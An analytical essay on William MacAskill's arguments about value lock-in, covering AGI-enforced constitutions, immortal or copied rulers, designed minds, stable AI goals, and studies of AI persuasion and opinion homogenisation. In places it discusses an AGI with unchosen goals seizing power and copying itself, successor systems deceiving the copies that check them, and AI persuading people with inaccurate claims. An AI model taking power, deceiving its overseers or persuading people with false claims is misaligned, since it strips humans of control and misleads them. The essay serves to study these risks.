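MacAskill wrote the 2025 essay to answer the objection that the effects of our actions "wash out", meaning that after long enough they make no predictable difference to how good the world is. His answer requires effects that could easily have failed to occur, that can be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime (assuming that lifetime is long), and that change the expected value of civilisation even in the very distant future. He calls this persistent path-dependence, and in a footnote he matches the three conditions to contingency, persistence and significance.

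The match isn't exact, because contingency in the earlier framework doesn't account for the chance of the event itself. That chance also matters when an effect could easily have failed to occur.

He prefers the new term for several reasons. "Lock-in" suggests a state that society *cannot* leave, which would exclude societies whose rulers could change things but won't. If lock-in instead means any state that will very probably persist, what counts depends on how finely one describes the state. Under a loose description, a pleasant and fairly ordinary society that lasts for thousands of years would count, although few people would call it locked in. Under a detailed one, a society stuck in an endless cycle of boom and bust would not count, because its condition keeps changing.

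While drafting the essay, MacAskill also found that the term "lock-in" confused people, and he worries that it makes them underestimate how much good they could do by changing the future's course. He now uses it only as shorthand for a large amount of path-dependence. There is no sharp boundary between path-dependence and lock-in, since nobody has said exactly how much uncertainty has to disappear.

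This makes his position easier to defend, but also more modest than the image of glass that sets once suggests. An event that permanently raised the chance of a good future from 50 to 55 percent would be persistent path-dependence, though hardly anyone would call it lock-in. Evidence for a small lasting effect like this does not support the claim that a single ideology could rule for a million years.

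MacAskill uses extinction as his standard of persistence, but he argues that even extinction may not be final. If humans died out and most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he gives about an even chance that aliens would settle this part of the cosmos. On these estimates, the chance that it would remain without a civilisation is at most about one in four. Preventing extinction would then mostly affect who lives here. He argues that if this can count as a lasting effect on the future, so can affecting which human society comes to dominate.

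### A locked-in society can still change

MacAskill mentions two mathematical models of a persistent state. The first is an *absorbing state*, which a process that jumps between states with fixed probabilities never leaves after entering. The second is an *attracting fixed point*, a state on which all nearby paths of a continuously changing process converge. A society in either state has stopped changing, at least in the respects the model describes.

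But a group of states can be absorbing even if none of its members is. Imagine a country that can at first move between democracy, monarchy, military rule and theocracy. After some event, it only alternates between monarchy and military rule. Each regime lasts a few decades, so people living there would think of their politics as turbulent. Yet the country's range of trajectories is fixed, because it can no longer become a democracy or a theocracy. MacAskill's example of boom and bust has the same structure.

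MacAskill also gives a looser example, in which either the United States or China becomes the dominant power after the creation of superintelligent AI that does what its developers want. The form of government might then change dramatically over time in either case, but he thinks which country became dominant could still affect the expected value of the future. Lock-in in this sense requires only that some outcomes become more likely and others less likely for a very long time, even if none becomes impossible.

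The strongest kind of lock-in would also tend to happen eventually, even if it is unlikely in any given century. Karnofsky points out that societies that avoid lock-in keep getting new chances to choose it, while a society that wants it could need only a few years to make it last. If the chance of entering an inescapable state is 1 percent per century, the total chance is about 63 percent over ten thousand years and nearly 100 percent over a hundred thousand. But as with the hazard rate of a norm, if the chance per century falls fast enough, the total never approaches certainty. The argument also requires the state to be inescapable. If locked-in societies also had a 1 percent chance per century of breaking out, then in the long run a society would be as likely to be free as locked in.

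### How much is a third of the variance?

MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century. He attributes most of the fall to events other than human extinction or AI systems taking power from humans. He offers no model for this estimate, so it is best read as his judgement.

Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread around their average. In the simplest case, the future is either good, with value 1, or bad, with value 0. If p is the chance that it is good, then

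variance = p(1 − p).

When the probability p of a good future is 50 percent, the variance, p(1 − p), is 0.25. Removing a third of it leaves 1/6. An event that does this moves p to about 79 percent if it goes well, or 21 percent if it goes badly. This is a much weaker condition than irreversibility, since a good future still has about one chance in five after the event goes badly.

If more than half of the fall in variance comes from events other than extinction and AI takeover, those events account for more than a sixth of the original variance. Removing exactly a sixth would move a probability of 50 percent to about 30 or 70 percent.

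The estimate is an average, so it is also compatible with much more extreme possibilities. If this century had a one-in-three chance of settling everything and otherwise settled nothing, the expected variance would still fall by a third. Someone who accepts MacAskill's figure could therefore think that complete lock-in is quite likely or that it will never happen.

Some fall in variance is almost guaranteed. A particular event can make the future more uncertain, but the variance can't go up on average across everything that might happen. The important question is how much of the fall happens this century. If humanity lasted a million years and every century mattered equally, each century would remove one ten-thousandth of the variance. MacAskill's figure is more than three thousand times that. A reduction that large is still far short of irreversibility, but it would make this century extraordinary.

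The two-outcome case is a simplification. Forethought's essay *Beyond Existential Risk* argues against assuming that every likely future is either extremely good or comparatively worthless. If the value of possible futures instead followed a bell curve, removing a third of the variance would narrow the curve by only 18 percent, and most outcomes that are plausible today would still be plausible.

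### Whose values?

The definition of global value lock-in refers only to powerful actors. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that leaders with loyal automated armies and bureaucracies could depend on a much smaller coalition of supporters. Everyone else's opinions might then keep changing for centuries without affecting how anyone governs, so opinion polls would show changing values even though the law stayed the same.

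The three kinds of permanent dystopia in Ord's *The Precipice* show how much this can vary. In an enforced dystopia, a small group imposes a world that the rest don't want. In a desired one, people want the world they have but are badly mistaken about its worth. In an undesired one, nobody wants the world they have, but the structure of society makes it almost impossible to coordinate a change. Footbinding worked somewhat like this for parents who disliked it but wanted their daughters to marry. "Value lock-in" is a misleading name for an undesired dystopia, because it locks in institutions rather than anyone's values.

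Powerful actors need not be human. If AI systems held most of the power and their goals never changed, human values could stay as varied as they are today but have no influence. This would still count as global value lock-in under the definition. People who want to preserve moral diversity among humans should therefore also care whether that diversity affects anything.

Lock-in can also apply to one person. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) defines "reward lock-in" as an AI system keeping an individual "unnaturally" attached to particular preferences while they interact. For example, a recommendation system might keep someone interested in a hobby they would otherwise drop. This kind of lock-in could end as soon as the person stopped using the system. It would come closer to MacAskill's meaning only if such systems were used throughout society for a very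 long time.

### Norms and ways of revising them

A society might permanently fix a particular norm, a broader principle, or only its method of revising norms and principles. A principle can stay in place while a norm under it changes. The American Constitution has prohibited "cruel and unusual punishments" since 1791, but the Supreme Court did not decide until 2005 that this forbids executing people for crimes they committed as minors.

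MacAskill includes values that contain "a recipe for how they might reflect and change over time", so he counts methods for changing values as values too. *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) quotes a passage from his book in which he writes that if lock-in is coming anyway, "open-minded, ecumenical, and morally exploratory" values would be better than narrow-minded ones. He adds that removing the risk of lock-in altogether would be better still.

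A society that permanently settled its moral questions by open debate would have a fixed method but might reach almost any conclusion. Under the definition based on uncertainty, its method would be locked in but its particular norms would not. Other methods determine their results in advance. Suppose a government instructs an AI system to work out what its founders would believe after long reflection and then enforce the answer. The work might take centuries, but if the answer depends only on what the founders believed at the start, the society's final values are already settled, even though nobody knows what they are. A method of revision therefore keeps values open only if later people can contribute something the founders did not.

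### Takeover or selection?

Hanson objects that MacAskill "mixes up two very different processes" that could end moral change. In one, an immortal power with stable values takes over the world and stops anyone from deviating. In the other, many groups keep competing in a stable environment until the fittest values become the most common. Hanson thinks that MacAskill's most dramatic predictions concern takeover, but that the regulations MacAskill favours are meant to deal with competition.

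These processes keep values in place for different reasons. A world dictator who changes his mind changes the world's values, whereas one of a thousand competing groups that does so loses ground to the others, and the overall mix of values recovers. The result of a takeover is also more contingent because it depends on who wins, while selection favours the same values whoever held them first, unless several outcomes are stable. Selection towards a single outcome therefore fails MacAskill's first condition for persistent path-dependence, though it could still fix values permanently without giving reformers any say in which ones.

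The passages that Hanson quotes only partly support his charge. MacAskill gives a coherent account of entrenchment in two stages, in which competition between cultures produces a winner and the end of competition then keeps that winner in place. But he also warns that under a laissez-faire approach "the forces of cultural evolution would dictate how the future goes", which sounds much more like Hanson's second process. Even there, he goes on in the same sentence to describe military ideologies suppressing all the others. So MacAskill discusses selection, but he usually expects it to end in dominance and says little about a world where competition never ends.

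Karnofsky distinguishes three possibilities. In "full discretionary lock-in", a government or coalition can fix whatever properties of society it chooses. Under "predictable competitive dynamics", military competition continues and favours the most ambitious, productive and aggressive beings, so the outcome is foreseeable although nobody chose it. In "true dynamism", the future stays open, perhaps because people deliberately keep it open. The AI researcher Beren Millidge draws a similar contrast between one dominant AI and many competing ones in *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (December 2025), and considers the scenario with many AIs fairly underexplored.

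It is unclear which values lasting competition would favour. Vallinder, in *Longtermism and Cultural Evolution*, credits competition between groups with the rise of large-scale human cooperation. The same pressure might reward honesty within a group and ruthlessness towards outsiders, so even someone confident that selection will decide which values last would be unsure what many of those values would be.

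Karnofsky's division also suggests a reply MacAskill could make. Even if selection always produced the same values, whether the world ended up under selection, under one ruler or in neither condition might be contingent. If people this century could affect which of these happened, they could influence the very long run even if they couldn't choose which values would win a competition.

Competition might also undo lock-in. A reader commenting on *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, a post presenting MacAskill's argument, predicts that actors who lock in their values will lose to those who keep the ability to change. This is plausible while rivals can still defeat one another, but it no longer applies once a single power has won, or if defence becomes so much easier than attack that every power can keep what it has. In Forethought's essay, MacAskill treats the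 second case as a separate route to persistence, in which many different value systems would last side by side without a takeover or further selection. Hanson's two processes don't include this possibility.

They also leave out the possibility that values could be locked in by agreement. Hanson thinks the only scenario in the book that comes close to producing a permanent takeover is a single AI very quickly becoming far more capable than all of humanity. But MacAskill also cites "AGI and Lock-in", which describes most of the world's economic and military powers agreeing to set up an institution that can defend itself and pursue its agenda for millions of years. This wouldn't require a single AI to outgrow everyone else. Schliesser objects that such an agreement requires something close to world peace, and rivals would indeed have to trust each other a great deal to create an institution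 that none of them could later overrule.

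## How could AI stop values from changing?

Every ruler who has tried to make a set of values permanent has died and had to rely on successors to preserve them. MacAskill argues in Forethought's "Persistent Path-Dependence" that advanced AI could remove this limit on human control, along with several others. He compares history to a roulette wheel, whose ball moves wildly before it settles in one slot. The analogy shows only that past change doesn't guarantee future change. To argue that values might stop changing, he has to explain what has changed them so far and how each cause could end.

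### What has kept values changing

MacAskill's essay points to five main causes of change. People die, and they can't pass their values on exactly to the young. Rival countries and ideologies displace one another. New technology upsets the existing balance of power. Rulers make mistakes, and floods or epidemics ruin their plans.

These causes often work together. China's government abolished the Confucian examinations in 1905, after foreign armies with better weapons had repeatedly defeated it and some of its senior officials had lost faith in the old curriculum.

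Removing a single cause would therefore achieve little. Suppose, as an invented example, that each of the five causes has a 2 percent chance per century of making a society abandon its values. The chance that the values survive ten thousand years is then about one in 24,000. If AI removed four of the causes, that chance would rise to 13 percent, but over a hundred thousand years the remaining cause would almost certainly change the values.

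MacAskill's main mechanisms remove different causes:

| Mechanism | What it could remove | What could still change values |
|---|---|---|
| AGI-enforced constitution | Death, imperfect transmission, many errors | Stronger rivals, a badly specified goal |
| Immortality | Death | Rivals, rulers who change their minds |
| Designed minds | Imperfect transmission | Rivals, designers who want something new |
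| Self-modification | Changes of mind | Rivals |
| Technological maturity | New technology, many errors | Rivals, persuasion |
| Concentrated power | Rivalry | The ruler's death or change of mind |
| Defence dominance | Conquest | Persuasion, death, imperfect transmission |

Self-modification acts on a sixth cause, which is that people change their own minds during their lives.

### A constitution enforced by AGI

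The most detailed proposal comes from "AGI and Lock-in" by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman. In MacAskill's summary, one country, company or alliance dominates the world after the arrival of AGI and wants to keep a constitution in force indefinitely. The constitution could be very complex. The dominant power would take four steps:

1. Align an AGI to the constitution, so that the system understands the text and has enforcing it as its goal.
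2. Give the AGI the power to enforce it. The AGI could run the country itself. Alternatively, designers could build all police and military robots to obey the constitution, to consult the AGI in unclear cases, and to stop anyone from building robots with other loyalties.
3. Store copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, in several places, so that no single disaster can destroy them all.
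4. Check its successors. Systems that keep learning also keep changing, so the operators reload the original AGI from time to time and use it to test whether the newer ones still have the same goal.

Earlier attempts at permanent law had nobody to enforce the law against the people who wrote it. The owners of Carolina, for example, could revise a constitution they had called unalterable. If an AGI enforced the law, even the people who wrote it might be unable to change it later, unless they had included a way to do so.

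MacAskill compares the fourth step to conjuring the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask them what the American Constitution means, instead of relying on the Supreme Court. Madison and Hamilton disagreed in 1791 about whether the Constitution allowed Congress to create a national bank. An exact copy of an AGI should at least give the same answer every time it gets the same question and the same information. But someone would have to tell it what had happened since its creation. Suppose a constitution from 2040 bans slavery, and three hundred years later its guardians ask the original AGI whether the ban covers copied minds doing unpaid work. The answer might depend heavily on who briefs the AGI and how.

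A country could adopt the plan at home without first dominating the world, but the result would last indefinitely only if that country later became dominant or could always hold on to its share of power. Two countries could also sign a treaty and have AGI enforce it. Each would need proof that all the other's military and police systems were loyal to the treaty, which would require a far better understanding of the inner workings of AI systems than anyone has now. MacAskill thinks both sides might want such treaties anyway to avoid war, though the treaties needn't be permanent.

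### Immortal rulers and designed citizens

Rulers could also keep their values in place by staying alive. Advanced AI might lead to medicine that prevents ageing, and a digital mind would not age. MacAskill imagines that Stalin, in the 1950s, had uploaded his mind or trained an AGI to imitate him closely. He could then have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself, and MacAskill thinks such a regime could last indefinitely if nobody outside interfered. But Stalin had many of his closest colleagues killed, so his copies might well have turned on one another. Copies with different jobs would also have different experiences and could come to disagree.

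A ruler who did die could still design the next generation. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems with preferences chosen by their makers, and parents may one day be able to choose their children's preferences too. He thinks the citizens of a future dictatorship would probably support it, because its rulers would have designed them to. The rulers would then not need to watch the citizens for signs of rebellion.

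Designed minds could also stop moral change without a dictator. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances mainly because older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. MacAskill wonders whether moral progress works the same way. If parents in 1700 could have chosen their children's moral views, most would probably have chosen their own, including their acceptance of slavery, and those children would have done the same. The effects of communist schooling in East Germany were fading soon after reunification. The effects of design might not fade like this, because each generation could be designed to want to pass on the same values.

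People might use similar technology on themselves. A religious believer could choose to be permanently certain of their faith, or a party member could prove their loyalty by making it irrevocable. MacAskill thinks ordinary people might face strong social pressure to make themselves unable to accept views their community finds repugnant. Someone who chose to obey a religious teacher, and also to want to keep obeying, would have no wish to undo the change. Such changes would matter in the long run mainly if the people who modified themselves also held power for a very long time.

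### Fewer inventions and fewer rivals

MacAskill's remaining mechanisms make it less likely that something will upset a ruler's plans. The first is technological maturity, the point at which a civilisation has discovered nearly everything it ever could. New inventions would then stop disrupting society, and advanced AI could help rulers foresee disasters and avoid mistakes. He thinks AGI might help develop many of the relevant technologies within years or decades. But values can also change without new technology, as they did when Quaker meetings expelled slaveholders in the 1770s.

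AI could stop values from changing by concentrating power, which removes rivalry. If AI systems speed up AI research, each advance could make the next one come faster, a process called an intelligence explosion. A country with a small lead could then become far stronger than all the others. A world dictator would never have to listen to an opposing argument, and MacAskill thinks the people most likely to become dictators are also unusually likely to be sadistic or narcissistic. He accepts that a dictator might give up power or reflect carefully on what is right, so dictatorship wouldn't settle the future completely.

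Defence dominance, where territory is much easier to defend than to attack, could have a similar effect without a single ruler. Castles and trenches gave defenders this advantage for a while, until attackers found ways round them. MacAskill suggests that it might become permanent in space, if nobody can conquer a star system that someone else holds. Sending small spacecraft at nearly the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies, might take only as much energy as the sun emits in minutes or hours. Whoever claimed or bought the star systems first could then own them for as long as they liked.

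A colony that no army can reach could keep what it owns, but its values might still change. Its people could convert to a new religion, or raise children who reject the old one. To keep its values fixed, the colony would also need something like immortality or an AGI-enforced constitution.

A reader commenting on Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of the essay, asks what would happen if several immortal powers with conflicting values kept fighting. Natural selection might then decide the outcome, and the future would be no more settled than the evolution of life on Earth. This is a good objection to the idea that immortality alone could stop values from changing, though it would no longer apply if one power won or defence became strong enough to protect them all.

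### Lock-in escape velocity

A government that wanted to fix its values might not need any of these technologies at the start. In MacAskill's idea of lock-in escape velocity, leaders use 10 years of fairly secure power to gain another 20, then use those 20 to gain another 40, and so on. The name echoes the idea in ageing research that people could live indefinitely once medicine added more than a year to life expectancy every year.

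A world government might fix its values in stages, spending its first decade preventing rivals from arming themselves, the next two decades replacing its police with loyal AI systems, and the following four decades putting an AGI-enforced constitution in place. It would need only ordinary political control for the first decade, and by the end of the seventy years it might have much stronger means of keeping its values fixed. Its aims could also grow, since leaders who at first wanted only to stay in office might later decide to fix particular laws.

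The sequence works only if the risk of failure drops quickly. If every period, however long, carries a 10 percent chance of failure, the government will eventually fall. If the risk instead starts at 10 percent and halves each time, the chance of lasting forever is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 and so on, which stays above about 81 percent. Each period is twice as long as the one before, so halving the risk per period means cutting the risk *per year* to roughly a quarter each time. Past governments have not managed this for long, but they also could not make exact copies of their most loyal officials.

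If MacAskill is right, the point of no return could come well before anyone can build an AGI-enforced constitution, and he thinks it may already be possible to reach escape velocity. He suggests that the American founders might have shaped the very long-term future. That would require the United States to win the race to superintelligence and then base AGI-enforced institutions on the founders' liberal ideas. But the founders couldn't have secured each stage in advance. Their constitution survived a civil war that its defenders might have lost, so their lasting influence would owe more to luck than to steadily growing control.

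### Will AGI arrive, and would anyone use it this way?

The argument has three steps. AGI must arrive, developers must be able to give it stable goals, and someone must want to fix their values in place and succeed. If these steps had chances of 80, 50 and 25 percent, each assuming the earlier ones, the chance of lock-in would be 10 percent. That happens to match the figure MacAskill gave Patel for this century, but the numbers here are only an illustration.

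MacAskill relies on forecasts from Metaculus, a website where people predict future events, to estimate when AGI will arrive. In August 2025 its forecasters gave a 77 percent chance of AGI by 2045, on one definition, and 90 percent by 2100. MacAskill put the chance that an intelligence explosion would begin within ten years at more than one in three. These forecasts make it reasonable to plan for AGI this century. But the definition matters, because a system could pass broad tests of ability and still be unable to run a police force or interpret a constitution for centuries. An error of twenty years would hardly affect whether values could become fixed for a million years, though it could affect whether people alive today have any influence over those values.

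The easiest premise to accept is that some people would want to stop values from changing. Many rulers have tried to entrench their power or wipe out rival beliefs, and MacAskill expects some to try again when they have better tools. He adds that people with decent values might think it reckless not to lock them in, since a later generation could turn to fascism. An intelligence explosion would also give governments respectable reasons to tighten their control. They might set up mass surveillance to stop terrorists from making biological weapons, then find that it also stops political opponents. Immortal rulers could also want to stay in power because they would enjoy it for much longer.

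But to succeed, they would need to beat other people who want different values. The more people who want to control the future, the harder it is for any one of them to do so, unless they can agree to share control.

### Can an AGI's goals stay fixed?

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson argues that immortality does not by itself make values stable. His examples include long-lived firms and nations, whose values often change, and individuals, who change theirs within a lifetime. He adds that software doesn't age, but programmers keep altering it and it "consistently rots". Hanson says some people imagine AGI systems with a separate part for values, which would stay the same while everything else changed, but he sees many good reasons to doubt this.

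A reader of his post replied that firms do age. Their founders leave, and the knowledge that made them successful gets lost. This helps MacAskill's case, because a firm that could reload its founders at any time would keep both them and their knowledge.

Software rot has a similar explanation. An old program usually stops working because people have changed the machines and other programs it depends on, not because its own code has changed. An institution that kept the old machines, or could simulate them exactly, could run the original program indefinitely.

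Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's main technical argument is that digital information can be preserved almost perfectly. Suppose an institution stores several copies of a file, compares them every year and corrects any bit (a 0 or 1) that differs from the majority. The file describing an AGI could contain a trillion bits. If each copy of a bit has an independent one-in-a-million chance of flipping in a year, then with three copies about three bits would still go wrong every year. With five copies, the expected number of errors falls to about ten in a million years. With seven, the chance of even one error in that time is about 1 in 30,000.

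This convincingly answers Hanson on storage. The argument also works if an AGI has no separate part for its values, because the institution can store the whole system. In 2021 Karnofsky called lock-in a weak point of his writing about this century. He described his treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy", with only some informal notes by Riedel to support it. "AGI and Lock-in" made the case much more carefully the following year.

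If the founders specified their values badly, the seven copies would preserve the mistake. The system must also keep learning to remain able to govern a changing world, but learning may make it drift from its original goal. Using the original to check its successors is a sensible compromise, but the majority rule helps less here than it does with stored bits. Bits in separate places fail independently, whereas identical copies of an AGI share the same blind spots, so a successor that can deceive one copy can probably deceive them all. Checking with several systems trained in different ways would help, provided that they all understood the constitution in the same way.

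Developers are far from meeting this standard with current AI systems. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) needed some language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to write messages as short as those of human debaters, about 54 words on average. Some models kept writing too much and others too little, so the researchers had to measure the results and change each model's target every day. For example, if a model averaged 70 words over the first half of the experiment, they would ask it for 38 in the second half. The final average across all messages was 55 words.

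This method resembles the fourth step of the AGI-enforced constitution in that both correct a system from outside whenever it goes off course. The method worked because anyone can count words, but nobody can measure loyalty to a constitution in a comparable way. The failure is only modest evidence about AGI. A language model that counts words poorly may still be good at pursuing a broad aim, and the same models in this study were very good at the persuasion they had been told to attempt.

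Developers don't seem to set the values of their models very precisely either. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' moral judgements of 116 short scenarios with those of a representative sample of Americans. Most models gave more weight to care and fairness, relative to loyalty, authority and sanctity, than the Americans did. Models from different companies differed systematically, so how a company builds its models affects their values. But every company's larger and more capable models were further from the human average than its smaller ones, and the companies probably didn't all intend this.

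If developers never learn to control an AGI's goals, nobody will be able to use one to enforce a chosen constitution. Values could still become fixed if an AGI with goals nobody chose took power and kept copies of itself.

### Do language models make people think alike?

AI might also fix values in place more gradually, without a dictator. Language models learn from what people write, people take up ideas from the models, and developers train new models on what those people write. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) suggest in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this loop could entrench existing beliefs until the alternatives nearly disappear.

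They begin with a mathematical model in which many people try to estimate an unknown number. Each person takes their own imperfect measurements and also listens to an AI adviser, which bases its advice on what everyone believes. People treat the advice as independent evidence, although it partly repeats their own opinions. Let N be the number of people plus the adviser, λ₁ the weight that the adviser gives to each person, and λ₂ the weight that each person gives to the adviser. The group settles on a confident false belief if

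(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1.

The left-hand side is the factor by which confidence grows each time it passes from the people to the adviser and back. With 100 people and both weights at 0.11, the factor is 1.21, so confidence grows by about a fifth on every round trip. Real evidence accumulates only at a steady rate, so errors in the early measurements can outweigh everything people learn later. If the factor is 1 or less, the group eventually finds the right answer.

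Qiu and colleagues call this a fairly weak condition. With 100 people, it holds if each gives the adviser a little over a tenth of the weight they give themselves and receives the same in return. They note that it doesn't automatically hold for very large groups, because people tend to trust each member of a large group less. The people in the model never talk to one another or discover that the adviser is repeating their own views. The unknown number also has a correct value, whereas moral questions may not have correct answers.

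Next, they simulated the loop by having GPT-4.1-Nano, a small language model, play both an authority and 100 people who consulted it. The simulated people began with differing opinions on four topics, such as whether population decline would be good for the young, taken from a Reddit debating forum. By the end, opinion on each topic had gathered near one extreme. This shows that the process can happen, but the researchers had told the simulated people, who never came across new evidence or spoke to a friend who disagreed, how much to trust the authority. Some of the agreement may also reflect the language model's own tendencies, since it played every part.

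Qiu and colleagues also looked for the effect in WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that some 167,000 people had with versions of ChatGPT over roughly a year. They measured how varied the concepts related to morality, politics or religion were in users' messages. Over the whole period, variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. On their main measure, however, the trend turned downwards after each of three updates to the models. When they followed the most active 1 percent of users individually, all six measures pointed towards less variety after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

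The researchers call this evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. The data also record what people typed rather than what they believed. Someone who starts using a chatbot mainly to write invoices will mention fewer moral ideas even if their moral views haven't changed.

Randomised trials are better at identifying causes than observational studies. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports trials in which language models made people's writing more alike and influenced the views and judgements they expressed. A person may accept a suggested sentence without believing it, so the trials are stronger evidence about what people say publicly than about what they believe. But what people say publicly also matters, because others learn from it what is acceptable in their society.

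*Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) warns that models may consistently promote some values over others. It also cites research in which people found moral advice from language models trustworthy, perhaps more so than advice from ethicists. If hundreds of millions of people ask a few similar models for advice, even a slight bias could move many of them in the same direction. However, *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that interacting with language models shifts people's priorities towards a personal focus, but only temporarily.

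### How long does persuasion last?

Hackenburg and colleagues tested how well AI can persuade people. In four experiments with 6,923 people, participants had a text conversation with either an AI system or a human persuader, without being told which. The topics were ten British policy questions and, in the last experiment, donating to charity. The human persuaders included professional fundraisers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who could win cash prizes and had time to prepare.

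The AI systems changed opinions more than any group of human persuaders did. They moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did on a 100-point scale. Among people who had opposed the policy discussed, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group. The AI systems also increased donations to Save the Children by about three times as much as the fundraisers did.

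AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come from how much information it can supply. An AI system made about 37 factual claims per conversation. When researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made only about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

Most of the effect had disappeared when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. The average effect of an AI conversation had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of a conversation with a human persuader from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. Repeated conversations might sustain or increase the effect, but nobody has tested that yet.

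These findings fall far short of showing value lock-in. People can change their minds about a policy without changing their basic values, and a change in opinion that shrinks by 85 percent within a year has not been locked in. Even a lasting loss of variety in people's views would not be enough, because a society in which everyone agrees may still be open to a good new argument, as Britain was in the 1780s, when most people had long accepted slavery. Lock-in requires something that makes later change very unlikely, and no current chatbot can stop its users from reading a book, joining a church or switching to a competitor.

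Language models could still affect which values become fixed. If most people's views have become similar by the time someone can use AGI to enforce a constitution, whoever writes it will probably include those views. Companies also decide which positions their models argue for, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that this could give the companies a good deal of power over public opinion.

In the meantime, AI may make values change faster. If a fourteen-minute conversation can win over nearly half of a policy's opponents, even briefly, campaigners on both sides have a stronger tool than Thomas Clarkson had. MacAskill expects an intelligence explosion to bring rapid social change and perhaps very persuasive new ideologies. He thinks rulers might respond by tightening their control, so values could change faster than ever shortly before they became fixed. The values that became permanent might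 then be ones that hardly anyone had held a decade earlier.

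## What follows if values are contingent and could be fixed?

MacAskill thinks we should be less sure that our values are right because they could easily have been different. He also thinks we should put off irreversible choices until we understand morality better, because someone might soon make values permanent. These conclusions need separate support, since a person could be certain of their own values and still fear that a dictator will make worse ones permanent.

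### Does contingency give people a reason for doubt?

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, MacAskill concluded from his example of a Nazi victory that "we're very far away from the moral truth". People raised after such a victory would have got their moral confidence from their upbringing, as we did, so confidence alone can't show who is right.

Philosophers have the same worry about other beliefs. *Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova 2016) starts with the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later noticed that Oxford students of his generation tended to accept a distinction between statements that are true because of what their words mean and statements whose truth depends on how the world is. Harvard students tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen was disturbed to think he accepted the distinction because he had gone to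 Oxford.

Vavova calls something an irrelevant influence if it has affected a belief but has no bearing on whether the belief is true. Nearly all beliefs have such influences, so if these always made a belief irrational, hardly anyone could rationally believe anything.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin replied that people with good reasons for a belief can count it as luck that their upbringing led them to it. Someone who thinks slavery is wrong can point to what it does to the enslaved, and that reason would be just as good if abolitionists had never met in London. Vavova objects that this reply would let people ignore even overwhelming evidence that they had made a mistake. If you learn that a hypnotist made you believe that Portland is the capital of Maine, you should doubt that belief, even though hypnosis has nothing to do with Maine. LSE's *The Origin of Belief* similarly argues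 that, because indoctrination usually produces false beliefs, it is irrational to assume that one is the lucky exception.

Schoenfield (2014), in *Permission to Believe*, argues that the same evidence sometimes allows more than one rational response, which removes some worries about upbringing. Vavova answers that people can still discover that they have broken their own standards, for instance by engaging in wishful thinking. Mogensen (2016), in *Contingency Anxiety and the Epistemology of Disagreement*, proposes that if contingency undermines a belief, it does so because of what disagreement implies. If Mogensen is right, the people in MacAskill's imagined history matter because they disagree with us, and their disagreement should count for little if it rests on false beliefs about Jews.

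An invented example shows how much confidence someone might lose. Suppose a person starts out undecided about a moral claim, then finds the arguments for it convincing and sees that everyone around them agrees. The arguments are nine times as likely to seem convincing if the claim is true as if it is false, and the agreement is three times as likely. If these two pieces of evidence are independent, the odds that the claim is true are 27 to 1, or about 96 percent. The person then learns that history would have produced the same agreement either way, so the odds fall to 9 to 1, or 90 percent. But if upbringing also determined which arguments seemed convincing, as Cohen feared, the person is back at 50 percent.

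Historical contingency seems to give us little reason to doubt that slavery is wrong. If most eighteenth-century Britons already sensed this, the accident was that somebody organised a campaign against it. Contingency is a more serious worry for attitudes that people absorb without much argument, such as how little most people care about chickens.

Values that were bound to arise would be no less open to doubt. If every industrial society became liberal because liberal norms help strangers to trade, liberal values would not be contingent, but their cause would still have nothing to do with whether they are true. Whether people came to a belief by responding to good reasons matters more than whether the belief was bound to arise.

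MacAskill's policies require only modest doubt, and he has a simpler argument for that doubt. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he observes that each generation's ideal society has looked obviously wrong to its descendants. If moral questions have right answers, at least one side must be mistaken whenever two generations disagree, so confident people are often wrong. This holds even if the descendants' judgement is contingent too.

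### The long reflection and the exploratory world

Doubt about today's values is a reason to wait before fixing them in place only if waiting is fairly safe. Suppose today's best values have an 80 percent chance of being good enough to keep forever, and further thought would raise that to 95 percent. Waiting is then better only if the chance that someone fixes bad values in place before then is below about 16 percent.

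MacAskill's ideal is therefore a long reflection in which humanity would be "safe from calamity", as *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* quotes the book, and could debate what a good life is. He thought it would be worth spending many centuries on this before locking in any values or settling other star systems. Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, cites proposed lengths ranging from "centuries (or more)" in Toby Ord's book to perhaps a million years in a 2018 interview with MacAskill.

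For the nearer future, the book also proposes more political and cultural experiments, including charter cities, which would try out different laws and forms of government. *The Problem with Longtermism* (Quillette, 2022), a review of the book, calls that idea quixotic and almost certainly counterproductive. MacAskill also wants free speech because he thinks moral views improve mainly through reason, reflection and empathy. A society isn't morally better because it has more children or a faster-growing economy, so he suggests international norms to stop any one country from becoming too populous, much as antitrust law stops one company from dominating a market.

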